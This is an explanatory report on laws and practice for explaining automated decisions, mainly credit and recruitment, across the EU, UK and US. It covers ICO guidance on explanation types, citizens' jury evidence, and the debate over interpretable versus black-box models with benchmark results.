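For lenders, a newer law closes much of that gap. Article 18(8) of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, through national laws that member states had to pass. It covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Consumers can ask for human intervention, a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their views, and a review. According to SmarterArticles, the explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* regards the GDPR as an important guide to what the explanation should contain, because the two laws use similar language.

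The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or place them on the market, and deployers, who use them. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that can put a system in this class, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and CV-sorting software as examples.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the businesses that deploy them can interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. A lender that buys a scoring model will depend on these instructions when an applicant asks why it refused a loan.

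Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the right does not cover safety components in infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply.

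Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides a right to an explanation. BEUC concludes that it will not apply where the GDPR's right does, and the same reasoning should hold for consumer credit. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of its GDPR equivalent. It matters most where a person makes the decision with an AI system's help and no sector-specific rule applies. If a recruiter reads the CVs that a model has ranked highly and then rejects a candidate, the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply, but Article 86 could.

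### Whether Article 86 applies yet

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act to give companies more time. It moved the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Many summaries describe this simply as a delay to the high-risk rules, so readers may assume that it includes Article 86.

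On the face of the amended text, however, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page shows. The regulation also leaves the article's wording unchanged and keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application.

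Two provisions nevertheless weaken Article 86 for now. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any system. An opponent could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists.

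Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. As amended, it applies the Act to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III's date of application only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date. If that date is 2 December 2027, every Annex III system in use today predates it, and its deployer would owe no explanation under Article 86 until the system's design changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

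The article exempts operators from "this Regulation" as a whole, which seems to favour the deployer. A narrower reading is possible, because the recital on this grace period is about manufacturers who want to keep selling an existing design without new certification, and explaining a decision to a rejected candidate requires no redesign. Until a court decides, the safest description is that Article 86 applies but probably cannot yet be enforced against most existing systems. A recruiter that plans to keep its software past 2027 would still be wise to keep a record of its reasons.

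The postponement also delays Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to an Annex III system. Even on the reading most favourable to rejected candidates, their right to ask for an explanation therefore began sixteen months before the AI Act requires anyone to tell them about the system.

Article 22 of the GDPR has not changed. Regulation 2026/1744 amends the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery, but not data protection law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed separate amendments that would reword Article 22 and make it easier for companies to argue that automation is necessary for a contract. The security company usd reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the rest of the package is still going through the legislative process, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027.

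### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards. The new articles are not retroactive, so they don't govern a refusal from January 2026.

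Article 22A sets the tests for meaningful human involvement and the significance of the effect. Article 22B restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as health information. Article 22C contains the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers adjust parts of the regime by regulation.

Under the old rule, the invented lender had to show that automation was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. It can now rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Leiu names one exception, "recognised legitimate interest". If the developers added an input for hospital stays, to be fair to people who missed payments while in hospital, the model would use health data. The lender would then need the applicant's explicit consent or would have to meet a stricter test, which requires both a basis in contract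 or law and a substantial public interest.

In exchange for this freedom, Article 22C requires the lender to give people information about the decisions it has made about them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 explains how this fits with the older duties. Its chapter *What rights do people have?* (2026) identifies three moments at which organisations must inform people:

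- When they first collect someone's information, they must say that they make automated decisions and describe the logic and likely consequences.
- When someone asks for their information, they must give these details again and should include any automated decisions already made about that person.
- When they make an automated decision, they must provide information about it without waiting for a request.

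A lender cannot satisfy the third duty by repeating its privacy notice. Leiu reports that the ICO expects information about the actual outcome and the specific factors that influenced it, so that the person can decide whether to contest it. For example, if a lender's notice lists income, time at an address and missed payments as factors it considers, the lender would have to tell a refused applicant how these counted in their own case.

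UK law has become more lenient than EU law about when an organisation may automate a decision, but stricter about requiring it to explain the decision afterwards without being asked. Under Article 15 of the EU's GDPR, CK, the claimant in *Dun & Bradstreet*, had to ask for an explanation. That judgment does not bind British courts, because it came after the UK left the EU's legal system, but they may take it into account. The UK's own Article 15 keeps the same wording, and the ICO, like the EU's Court of Justice, advises against overly technical accounts of algorithms.

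The version of the ICO's document described here is a draft, and its consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). It will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which will carry more legal weight and which the ICO must prepare under regulations in force since 12 May 2026. Leiu expected the code later in the year, but the ICO still described it as forthcoming in November, and on 2 November Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it. An organisation designing a system now should follow the articles of the law, use the draft as the best evidence of how the regulator reads them, and expect to revise its letters when the code arrives.

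### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but it has an older and in some ways more demanding rule for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974 and later amended, entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days.

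Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, a lender using a scoring system must give the factors that actually led to the refusal, and may not leave out a principal reason even if the applicant would find its connection with creditworthiness hard to see. A letter that left out the applicant's short time at an address, as ISO/IEC's specification might allow, would break this rule if that was a principal reason.

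According to the commentary, a lender also need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The Court of Justice, by contrast, requires companies to explain how they used the data. American applicants are therefore likely to receive a short, accurate list of factors and have to work out for themselves how each one counted against them.

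The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. The circular only interpreted existing law, so the duty to give reasons does not depend on it. In practice this duty limits the choice of model, since a lender that cannot extract specific reasons from a model cannot lawfully use it to refuse people. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant that they have the right to get a free copy and dispute errors.

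California has gone further for other kinds of decision. Its privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, completed rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for that use, so many are still preparing in December 2026.

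The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business must notify people before it uses the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. If a person asks, the business must explain the system's logic and how it used the output in their case. It can withhold trade secrets and, unlike a company in the EU, does not have to submit them to a regulator or court first.

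The new rules will affect lenders less than the word "lending" suggests, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. Employers and landlords have no such broad exemption, so the rules may do more for a Californian whose rental application a model rejects than for one whose loan application a bank rejects.

### Who is owed what

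| Law | Decisions covered | What the recipient is owed | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Notice of such decisions, their logic and likely consequences | On collection, or within a month if the data came from elsewhere | In force |
| EU GDPR, Article 15 | The same | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Within a month of a request, with possible extension | In force |
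| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The same | Human intervention, a hearing and a chance to contest | After the decision | In force; proposed changes pending |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments involving automated processing | An explanation, human intervention and a review | On request | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of Annex III systems, with significant adverse effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request | Applies since 2 August 2026, but probably not to most existing systems |
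| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Solely automated, with significant effects | Information about the particular decision, human intervention and a chance to contest | Information without a request | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit refusals, automated or not | The specific principal reasons | Within 30 days of a completed application, or on request | In force |
| California's automated decision rules | Significant decisions without human involvement | Notice, an opt-out with exceptions, and an account of the logic and outcome | Before use, and on request | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |

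All of these rights belong to the decision recipient. Article 13 of the AI Act will help deployers from December 2027, but none of the laws in the table entitles a loan officer to know what a score of 0.50 means, so the employer has to decide whether to explain it.

The laws also leave the quality of an explanation largely open. They use words such as "meaningful" and "clear" without specifying how an organisation should check whether anyone has understood it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale to point out that an accurate list of factors does little for a person who cannot use it to contest or correct the decision. No statute removes this problem. BEUC has asked the EU for guidelines on Article 86 that would link explanations to complaints and encourage deployers to explain without waiting for a request, though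 a careful organisation could already do both.

The largest gap concerns decisions that a person makes with a model's help. If a loan officer genuinely weighs the score against other evidence before refusing a British applicant, Article 22C does not apply, and the lender's general duties of fairness and transparency do not specify what reasons it must give. Under the ICO and Turing guidance, the lender should still explain the refusal.

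## Deciding who needs which explanation

An organisation that knows the minimum the law requires it to explain still has to decide what to tell each person. For example, it must decide whether a refused applicant should hear about the model's weights, its error rate or the team that handles complaints. The British principle "consider context" covers this choice. The ICO turns the principle into a procedure, with six types of explanation and five factors for choosing among them.

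### The six types of explanation

The wording in the right-hand column is invented for the refused loan.

| Type | Question it answers | What the lender could write |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why did the decision come out this way? | "Your income and your two years at your address counted in your favour, but not by enough to offset a missed payment and reach our pass mark." |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system, and who can review the decision? | "Our credit risk team manages the model. To ask for a review, contact the lending review team, which will reply within ten working days." |
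| Data | What information did the organisation use, and where did it come from? | "We used the income and address history on your form, and a payment record from a credit agency." |
| Fairness | How does the organisation guard against bias, and did it treat this person equitably? | "We compare refusal rates for men and women every three months." |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable, secure and robust is the system? | "In our tests on past loans, about half of the borrowers with your score repaid." |
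| Impact | What could the decision mean for this person and for society? | "A refusal does not stop you from applying again. We also monitor whether the model is shutting tenants out of credit." |

A responsibility explanation is almost entirely process-based, but the ICO also wants it to describe what happens after the decision, including how long a review takes and what the reviewer will consider. The contact it lists can be a team instead of a named person. A data explanation sometimes has to cover the output as well as the inputs. For example, a fraud detection system may describe a customer only by a "distance" from other customers' spending, which the customer can't interpret without help.

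To explain fairness, the ICO suggests telling people whether someone similar to them, but of a different gender or ethnicity, would have received the same decision. The invented loan model passes this test because neither gender nor ethnicity is an input, so it would pass even if the address points kept most young tenants from borrowing.

Safety and performance explanations are limited because, as the ICO acknowledges, an organisation may be unable to guarantee that a system was accurate in an individual case. Impact explanations often work best before a decision, when people can still choose whether to take part.

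### The five contextual factors

After the juries and roundtables of 2019, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute listed seven features of a decision that might affect what people want explained. The final guidance has five, which the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* matches to types of explanation:

- Domain is the sector or setting. Safety-critical settings call for safety and performance explanations, and settings with a history of discrimination call for fairness explanations. The ICO calls this perhaps the most crucial factor.
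- Impact is how severely, and in what way, a decision affects someone. Losing one's liberty is at one end of the scale, and being sent to a particular airport ticket counter is at the other. High impact favours fairness, safety and performance, and impact explanations.
- Data means the kind of information the model uses. People can question or change social data, such as spending habits, so rationale, data and fairness explanations are useful. With biological data, such as genes, they may care more about what the result means and whether the system is reliable.
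- Urgency is how quickly someone must act. A person with little time mainly needs to know what will happen next and whether the system is safe.
- Audience covers people's expertise and any needs that affect how they receive an explanation. The ICO's general rule is to accommodate the most vulnerable.

These factors can conflict. Product recommendations have a low impact, but a system that shows advertisements for leadership jobs mainly to men still needs a fairness explanation. The ICO therefore offers no formula for weighing them and wants organisations to consider all the factors together, case by case.

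### Making the selection

In *Task 1*, the first of six practical tasks in the ICO's guidance, an organisation starts choosing explanation types before it designs or buys a system. The lender starts with the rationale and responsibility types because most people will need to know why the system reached its result and who answers for it. Prioritising these types at this stage means setting up the processes and records that make the explanations possible. The explanations don't have to come first for every recipient, although the ICO recommends including them where practical.

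Next, the lender considers its sector. Loan applicants expect reasons that match ordinary lending standards, and they may worry about discrimination, so the lender adds a fairness explanation. It then considers the possible harm, which also determines how much detail to give. The ICO contrasts a system that sorts complaints for a luxury goods retailer with one that sorts patients in a critical care unit, which needs far more explanation. The possible harm from a refused loan falls between the two. The inputs are social data that may contain mistakes, so the lender adds a data explanation too.

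Most applicants get the rationale, responsibility, data and fairness explanations, with the other two types available to anyone who wants them. The loan officer has to know what a score of 0.50 means and when the model is unreliable, so the safety and performance explanation is near the top of her list. The auditor probably needs all six types, mostly in their process-based form.

Finally, the lender records its choices and the reasons for them. An entry might read: "We will give applicants the safety and performance explanation on request, because an average error rate will not help them judge their own refusal. We will reconsider this if callers often ask about accuracy." The ICO admits that the selection is "not an exact science" and that some people will want the types of explanation the organisation ranked lower.

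### Why recruitment and cancer diagnosis end differently

In one of the ICO's two cases, a company uses a model to filter CVs, and each applicant receives an interview or a rejection. If the company's past data shows that people who attended certain all-male schools often went on to highly paid executive jobs, the model could learn to favour those schools. It would then discriminate against applicants who are not men, even if gender is not an input.

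Fairness therefore comes next, after rationale and responsibility. The ICO adds that applicants may want an impact explanation, to see how the recruiter considered the tool's effect on them, and a data explanation, to see which parts of their CV counted.

In the medical case, a system trained on millions of images from MRI scans helps a radiologist find cancer. It may fail unexpectedly on an unfamiliar pattern or object, and a missed tumour could be fatal. Safety and performance come next, so the hospital should be able to show that testing found the system accurate and robust. Fairness may still matter, because a system that learned mostly from one group's scans may perform worse on another's.

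The priorities differ because different failures are likely in each case. A rejected applicant fears that the company used an illegitimate reason and may want to challenge the decision or improve the next application. A patient mostly fears that the result is wrong and can't change the scan by behaving differently. The radiologist may rely on the rationale more than the patient does, since the ICO points out that a reliable rationale supports the judgement of medical professionals.

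### How two citizens' juries voted

Much of the evidence that context matters comes from the citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) gives the full results. The organisers chose the 36 jurors, 18 in each city, from 451 applicants to broadly resemble the population of England in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The organisers also tried to match the range of views on automation in a national survey. One expert witness argued for accuracy and another for explanation. The criminal justice scenario was about choosing which offenders would enter a rehabilitation programme instead of being prosecuted.

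In each of the four scenarios, the jurors voted anonymously for one of the three imaginary systems:

| Scenario | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors talked about saving lives and wasting fewer kidneys. One compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out. That comparison fits a patient who gets the kidney, but a patient the system has passed over several times might want to know much more. In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted that a job had a single best candidate, and they valued feedback that applicants could use. In criminal justice, many doubted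 that a machine could do the task without human involvement.

The majority for partial explanation in the recruitment scenario is weaker evidence than it appears from the combined vote, because it came mostly from Coventry. There, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the system with partial explanations, while the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems. Jurors on the same panel had spent days talking to one another, so their votes were not independent. The two juries voted similarly in the other scenarios.

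The juries' design limits what anyone can conclude from the votes. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, without claiming that real systems perform at those levels. Their question also assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, although a simple model is sometimes about as accurate as a complex one. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge that the wording may have led jurors to think about the majority for whom the system is right. Some people at the industry roundtables wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis themselves. The types of witness also varied between scenarios. Jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke charity worker in the healthcare scenarios, but in the other two they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, not from job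 applicants or offenders.

The votes also provide little evidence about most of the six explanation types. A "full explanation" meant that someone could trace the system's reasoning from start to end, which is a rationale explanation. Nobody asked whether stroke patients would prefer evidence of safety, so the ICO's advice on that point is only a reasonable inference. Always explaining responsibility has somewhat better support, because jurors asked who would be accountable for a mistake only in the healthcare scenarios, where they were most willing to do without reasons.

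The ICO went further than the jurors by making rationale explanations a default. No juror thought that organisations should explain AI decisions in every context, and only one wanted explanations where a human decision-maker would not normally give any. But in the choices the jurors were given, the systems that could explain their decisions made more mistakes. A lender using a three-input formula can explain a refusal without making the formula less accurate, so the jurors' main reason for giving up explanations doesn't apply.

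### Finding out what people want explained

Most organisations could not afford five days with a jury. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheaper way to begin, the "who, what, how" framework. A team asks who needs the explanation, what it should cover and how to deliver it. "Who" can mean developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, or subjects (the people the decisions affect). "What" includes whether to explain one prediction or the whole model, and how much computing the explanation will require.

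Dhar and colleagues imagine a hospital model that estimates whether a patient with heart failure will be back in hospital within 30 days. They design its explanation for a busy clinician and choose a feature attribution, shown as a ranked bar chart. They then criticise their own design for leaving out the patient and for treating a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor as the same user. If past hospital stays partly reflect poverty, the chart may also present a social disadvantage as a neutral medical fact.

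The framework puts the audience first, whereas the ICO treats it as one factor among five. Starting with the audience suits a lender that must satisfy an applicant, a loan officer and an auditor. But a team can answer all three questions without consulting any of these people. Dhar and colleagues describe subjects as having little knowledge of technical matters or the field, which would probably be wrong for an accountant who has been refused a loan.

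Question banks let people draw on questions that others have asked. The original XAI Question Bank collected designers' and developers' questions about AI systems. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, extended it by interviewing 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each imagined voting on whether to adopt one of two systems: a model that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work, or a wristband that detects falls. They had 15 minutes to ask whatever they liked and another 15 with a shortened version of the bank.

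Participants asked questions that the experts' bank had left out, such as why an institution wanted the system, what consequences its use would have and how it would affect the relationship between counsellor and job-seeker. Those who saw high risks tended to ask about the institution's intentions, while those who saw low risks asked how the system worked. None of the ICO's six explanation types quite covers "why are you doing this at all?", although an organisation that follows the transparency principle should answer it.

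Most questions about data, and many about technical details, came only after participants had seen the bank. A list can remind people of something they would have missed, or it can lead them to repeat the experts' interests as their own. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, tested when to introduce a list by asking employees at a German IT consultancy what they wanted explained about the company's personnel software. Nine people who spoke freely in interviews before seeing a list of categories named an average of 14.8 distinct needs each, compared with 11.7 for nine who saw the list at the start. Nobody in the first group mentioned security or privacy until they saw the list.

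Interviews also produced more needs per person than group discussions or an online survey. The survey had 188 usable responses and found the most needs in total (364), but with more repetition. Klünder recommends combining surveys with interviews. The groups were small, and employees describing office software are in a different position from someone who has just been refused a loan. Still, asking an open question before showing a list takes very little effort.

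When designers study what explanations people need, whom they ask matters as much as the method they use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends representative samples of all of a system's stakeholders, and describes earlier work that gave 16 people scenarios from nuclear sites and asked what they would want to know. According to *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (2026), explanation needs are highly subjective and vary with experience and the context of use, so interviewing only a few similar people could easily mislead a designer.

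People also tend to say yes when asked if they want an explanation, because they give up nothing by doing so. Klünder calls this the "why-not mentality". The juries avoided it by making people give something up in return for an explanation, even if the trade-off was artificial. A lender could create a more natural trade-off by showing recently refused applicants a short letter with room for only three of the six types of explanation, and asking which three they would keep.

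### Whether "context" lets organisations off

An organisation that is allowed to choose its explanations according to context can choose the ones that serve its own interests. Suppose the lender suspects that its address points are hard to defend. It could decide that applicants mainly want reassurance and send them a paragraph about rigorous testing. Every sentence might be true, but the applicant would learn nothing about the address points. The ICO's scheme could help the lender justify this, since it lists reassurance or trust among the purposes of four of its six explanation types. Dhar and colleagues warn that institutions often give people enough information to comply with a decision but not enough to challenge it.

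According to the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, participants in the roundtable for executives thought that some organisations blamed technical difficulty for their lack of explainable systems when the real obstacles were cost and resources. A company could use "context" as a similar excuse.

An organisation isn't completely free to choose which explanations to give. The law sets a minimum in every context, and the ICO's guidance starts with rationale and responsibility explanations, which rules out a letter that offers only reassurance. The organisation must also record why it chose each type. If the lender wrote that applicants did not need to know about the address points, an auditor could compare that entry with the questions applicants had asked. But keeping a record restrains an organisation only if it expects someone to read it, and the guidance is not a statutory code.

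Consulting the people affected would be a stronger check, but the procedure does not clearly require it. The ICO calls for technical, policy, compliance and subject experts to have "inclusive dialogue" about a system's impact. A 2021 workbook on the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute guidance contains a workshop of about three hours in which 20 to 25 participants choose explanation types for a model used in children's social care. The written case study describes the families' worries, but the instructions do not include inviting any families.

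van der Veer and colleagues concluded from the juries that policymakers should actively consult the public about explaining AI. An organisation can apply the same advice to its own system. The lender could interview refused applicants before settling its list, record where it departed from their answers and why, and let any applicant ask for the types it had ranked lower. It could still choose badly, but an applicant who wanted to know about the address points would no longer depend on the lender's guess about what applicants want.

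## Choosing a model and extracting its reasons

A lender that has decided to tell applicants why it refused them needs a way to find the reasons. With the three-input formula, anyone with a calculator can find them. If the lender replaced the formula with a model that adds together the outputs of thousands of decision trees, it would need a separate tool to extract the reasons and a way to check that the tool was right.

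### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for avoiding this problem. It proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

Rudin's main objection is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the model's calculations everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and the organisation wouldn't need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and a rejected applicant can't tell which group they are in.

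Even an explanation that agrees with nearly every prediction may give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts from age and criminal history whether a defendant will be arrested again. Both inputs correlate with race in the American data Rudin has used, so a separate explanatory model could reproduce most of the predictions by using race. A defendant reading its explanation would think the prediction was due to being black, although the original model did not use race as an input. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted its own model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race.

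Complicated models also cause practical problems. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of them, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges have to account for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. The loan officer likewise has to allow for circumstances outside the model when an applicant missed a payment while in hospital. If she has the formula, she can see that the missed payment took 0.9 points off the score and work out the score without it, whereas with a black box she would have to guess.

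Rudin compares COMPAS with a model of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by looking for the list that minimises

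share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the model. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule reduces error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this kind are hard to solve exactly, which is one reason interpretable models can take more effort to build, although CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

The comparison is good evidence that courts gain nothing from keeping COMPAS secret, but weaker evidence about models that are opaque because they are complex. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin acknowledges that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin's argument about complex models relies on other studies of reoffending and on experience in energy, healthcare and finance.

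### What a complex model can offer

When a simple model wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant whom a more accurate model would have accepted, a clear explanation does little to make up for the refusal. The survey *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that interpretable models cannot adequately represent many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Most of the citizens' jurors reasoned similarly about the stroke and kidney cases.

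This argument is strongest when the data consist of variables that aren't meaningful individually. A single pixel of a scan means nothing by itself, so a formula with a weight for each pixel would explain very little. The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* accepts that the most effective methods for classifying images, recognising speech or spotting anomalies in video are likely to be opaque.

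Another objection is that "interpretable" models are less clear than their name suggests. *No silver bullet*, a 2023 paper, notes that the term has no rigorous definition and argues that such models need explaining too. Earlier work by the same researchers found that the path through a decision tree can contain conditions that make no difference to the result. For example, a tree might check an applicant's income, then years at an address, then missed payments, and refuse the applicant for missing one. If it would have refused them whatever their income, a letter that lists the whole path gives a spurious reason. The ICO also warns that people will struggle to follow a very deep tree or a very long list of rules. Explanations of simple models therefore need checking, but a small tree is still easier to explain than a large neural network because an analyst can find the redundant conditions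 and remove them.

### Whether accuracy is lost on tabular data

Most decisions about loans, jobs and benefits use tabular data, which fit in a spreadsheet with one row for each person. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes the usual view in lending that logistic regression is easy to interpret but may predict less well than large collections of decision trees.

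A newer kind of interpretable model complicates this view. An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, replaces each weight in the loan formula with a curve that it learns from the data:

z = b + f₁(income) + f₂(years) + f₃(missed)

Here b is a constant, and each f turns one input into points. In an EBM, the first two years at an address might add a lot to the score and the tenth might add nothing, which a single weight of 0.20 can't express. Anyone can still read an applicant's points off three graphs and add them up. Some EBMs also include terms for pairs of inputs, which are harder to read.

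Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets in *TabArena*. The four datasets below concern credit. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen good borrower a better score than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The logistic regression and the EBM used their default settings. The last column gives the best result from any model, with or without tuning.

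| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.864 | 0.867 |
| Home equity loans | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| German credit | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.796 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 |

On these datasets, lenders would lose some accuracy with plain logistic regression, especially for credit cards, but very little with an EBM. The German dataset is so small that the differences between models on it could easily be due to chance.

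EBMs do less well across the whole benchmark. Based on Erickson and colleagues' ratings, the leading neural network should beat a tuned EBM on about five datasets in six. The gap is sometimes large. In predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon, the best model had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.807 for the best EBM.

Other comparisons favour the EBM more. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models built from curves of this kind with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), an EBM had the highest average AUC on 40 datasets, at 0.919 against 0.917 for the two strongest tree-based models. However, its lead was clearer on the 16 artificial datasets.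 *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.843 for an EBM predicting heart disease and 0.844 for the best alternative. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the alternative took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

That alternative was a tabular foundation model, which its developers had already trained on many other tables. In *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, mindfulmodeler reports that the newest models of this type win about 83% of comparisons on a benchmark of 189 classification tasks. A win rate counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one, so a lender can't use it to work out how much accuracy would be lost by choosing a simpler model.

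A lender also has to choose among interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets but did not compare them with black boxes. EBMs performed best overall. In classification tasks, such as predicting default, the other methods had no stable order, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which would do best, so a lender has to try several. Searching for the smallest good decision tree took about a hundred times as long as building an ordinary one. The resulting trees were much smaller but predicted slightly less well.

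Rudin's claim therefore holds up well for credit data, though not for every tabular dataset, provided that "interpretable" includes models with curves as well as short points tables. Benchmarks can also understate the benefits of an interpretable model, because they fix the data in advance. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

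### When the ICO accepts a black box

According to the ICO, the standards for justifying credit decisions largely require fully transparent systems. Its advice on other systems depends partly on the kind of data they use. An organisation that uses data about people's behaviour or social characteristics should avoid black boxes because of the risk of discrimination. Biological or physical data can justify a more complex model, particularly in scientific research.

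Less conventional data, such as social media posts or readings from a phone's motion sensor, count as social data when they support decisions about individuals. A lender that used GPS locations in its model would have to record what they were meant to indicate about an applicant. This requirement could stop some bad ideas early, since a team that can't explain what the data indicate probably shouldn't use them.

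An organisation that still wants a black box should meet four conditions:

- It has thoroughly considered the model's possible impacts and risks in advance.
- The use case, and the organisation's own skills and resources, support responsible design and use.
- Additional tools can explain the model well enough for the setting, and can give people meaningful information about the reasons for any given result.
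- It has documented how it reached its choice.

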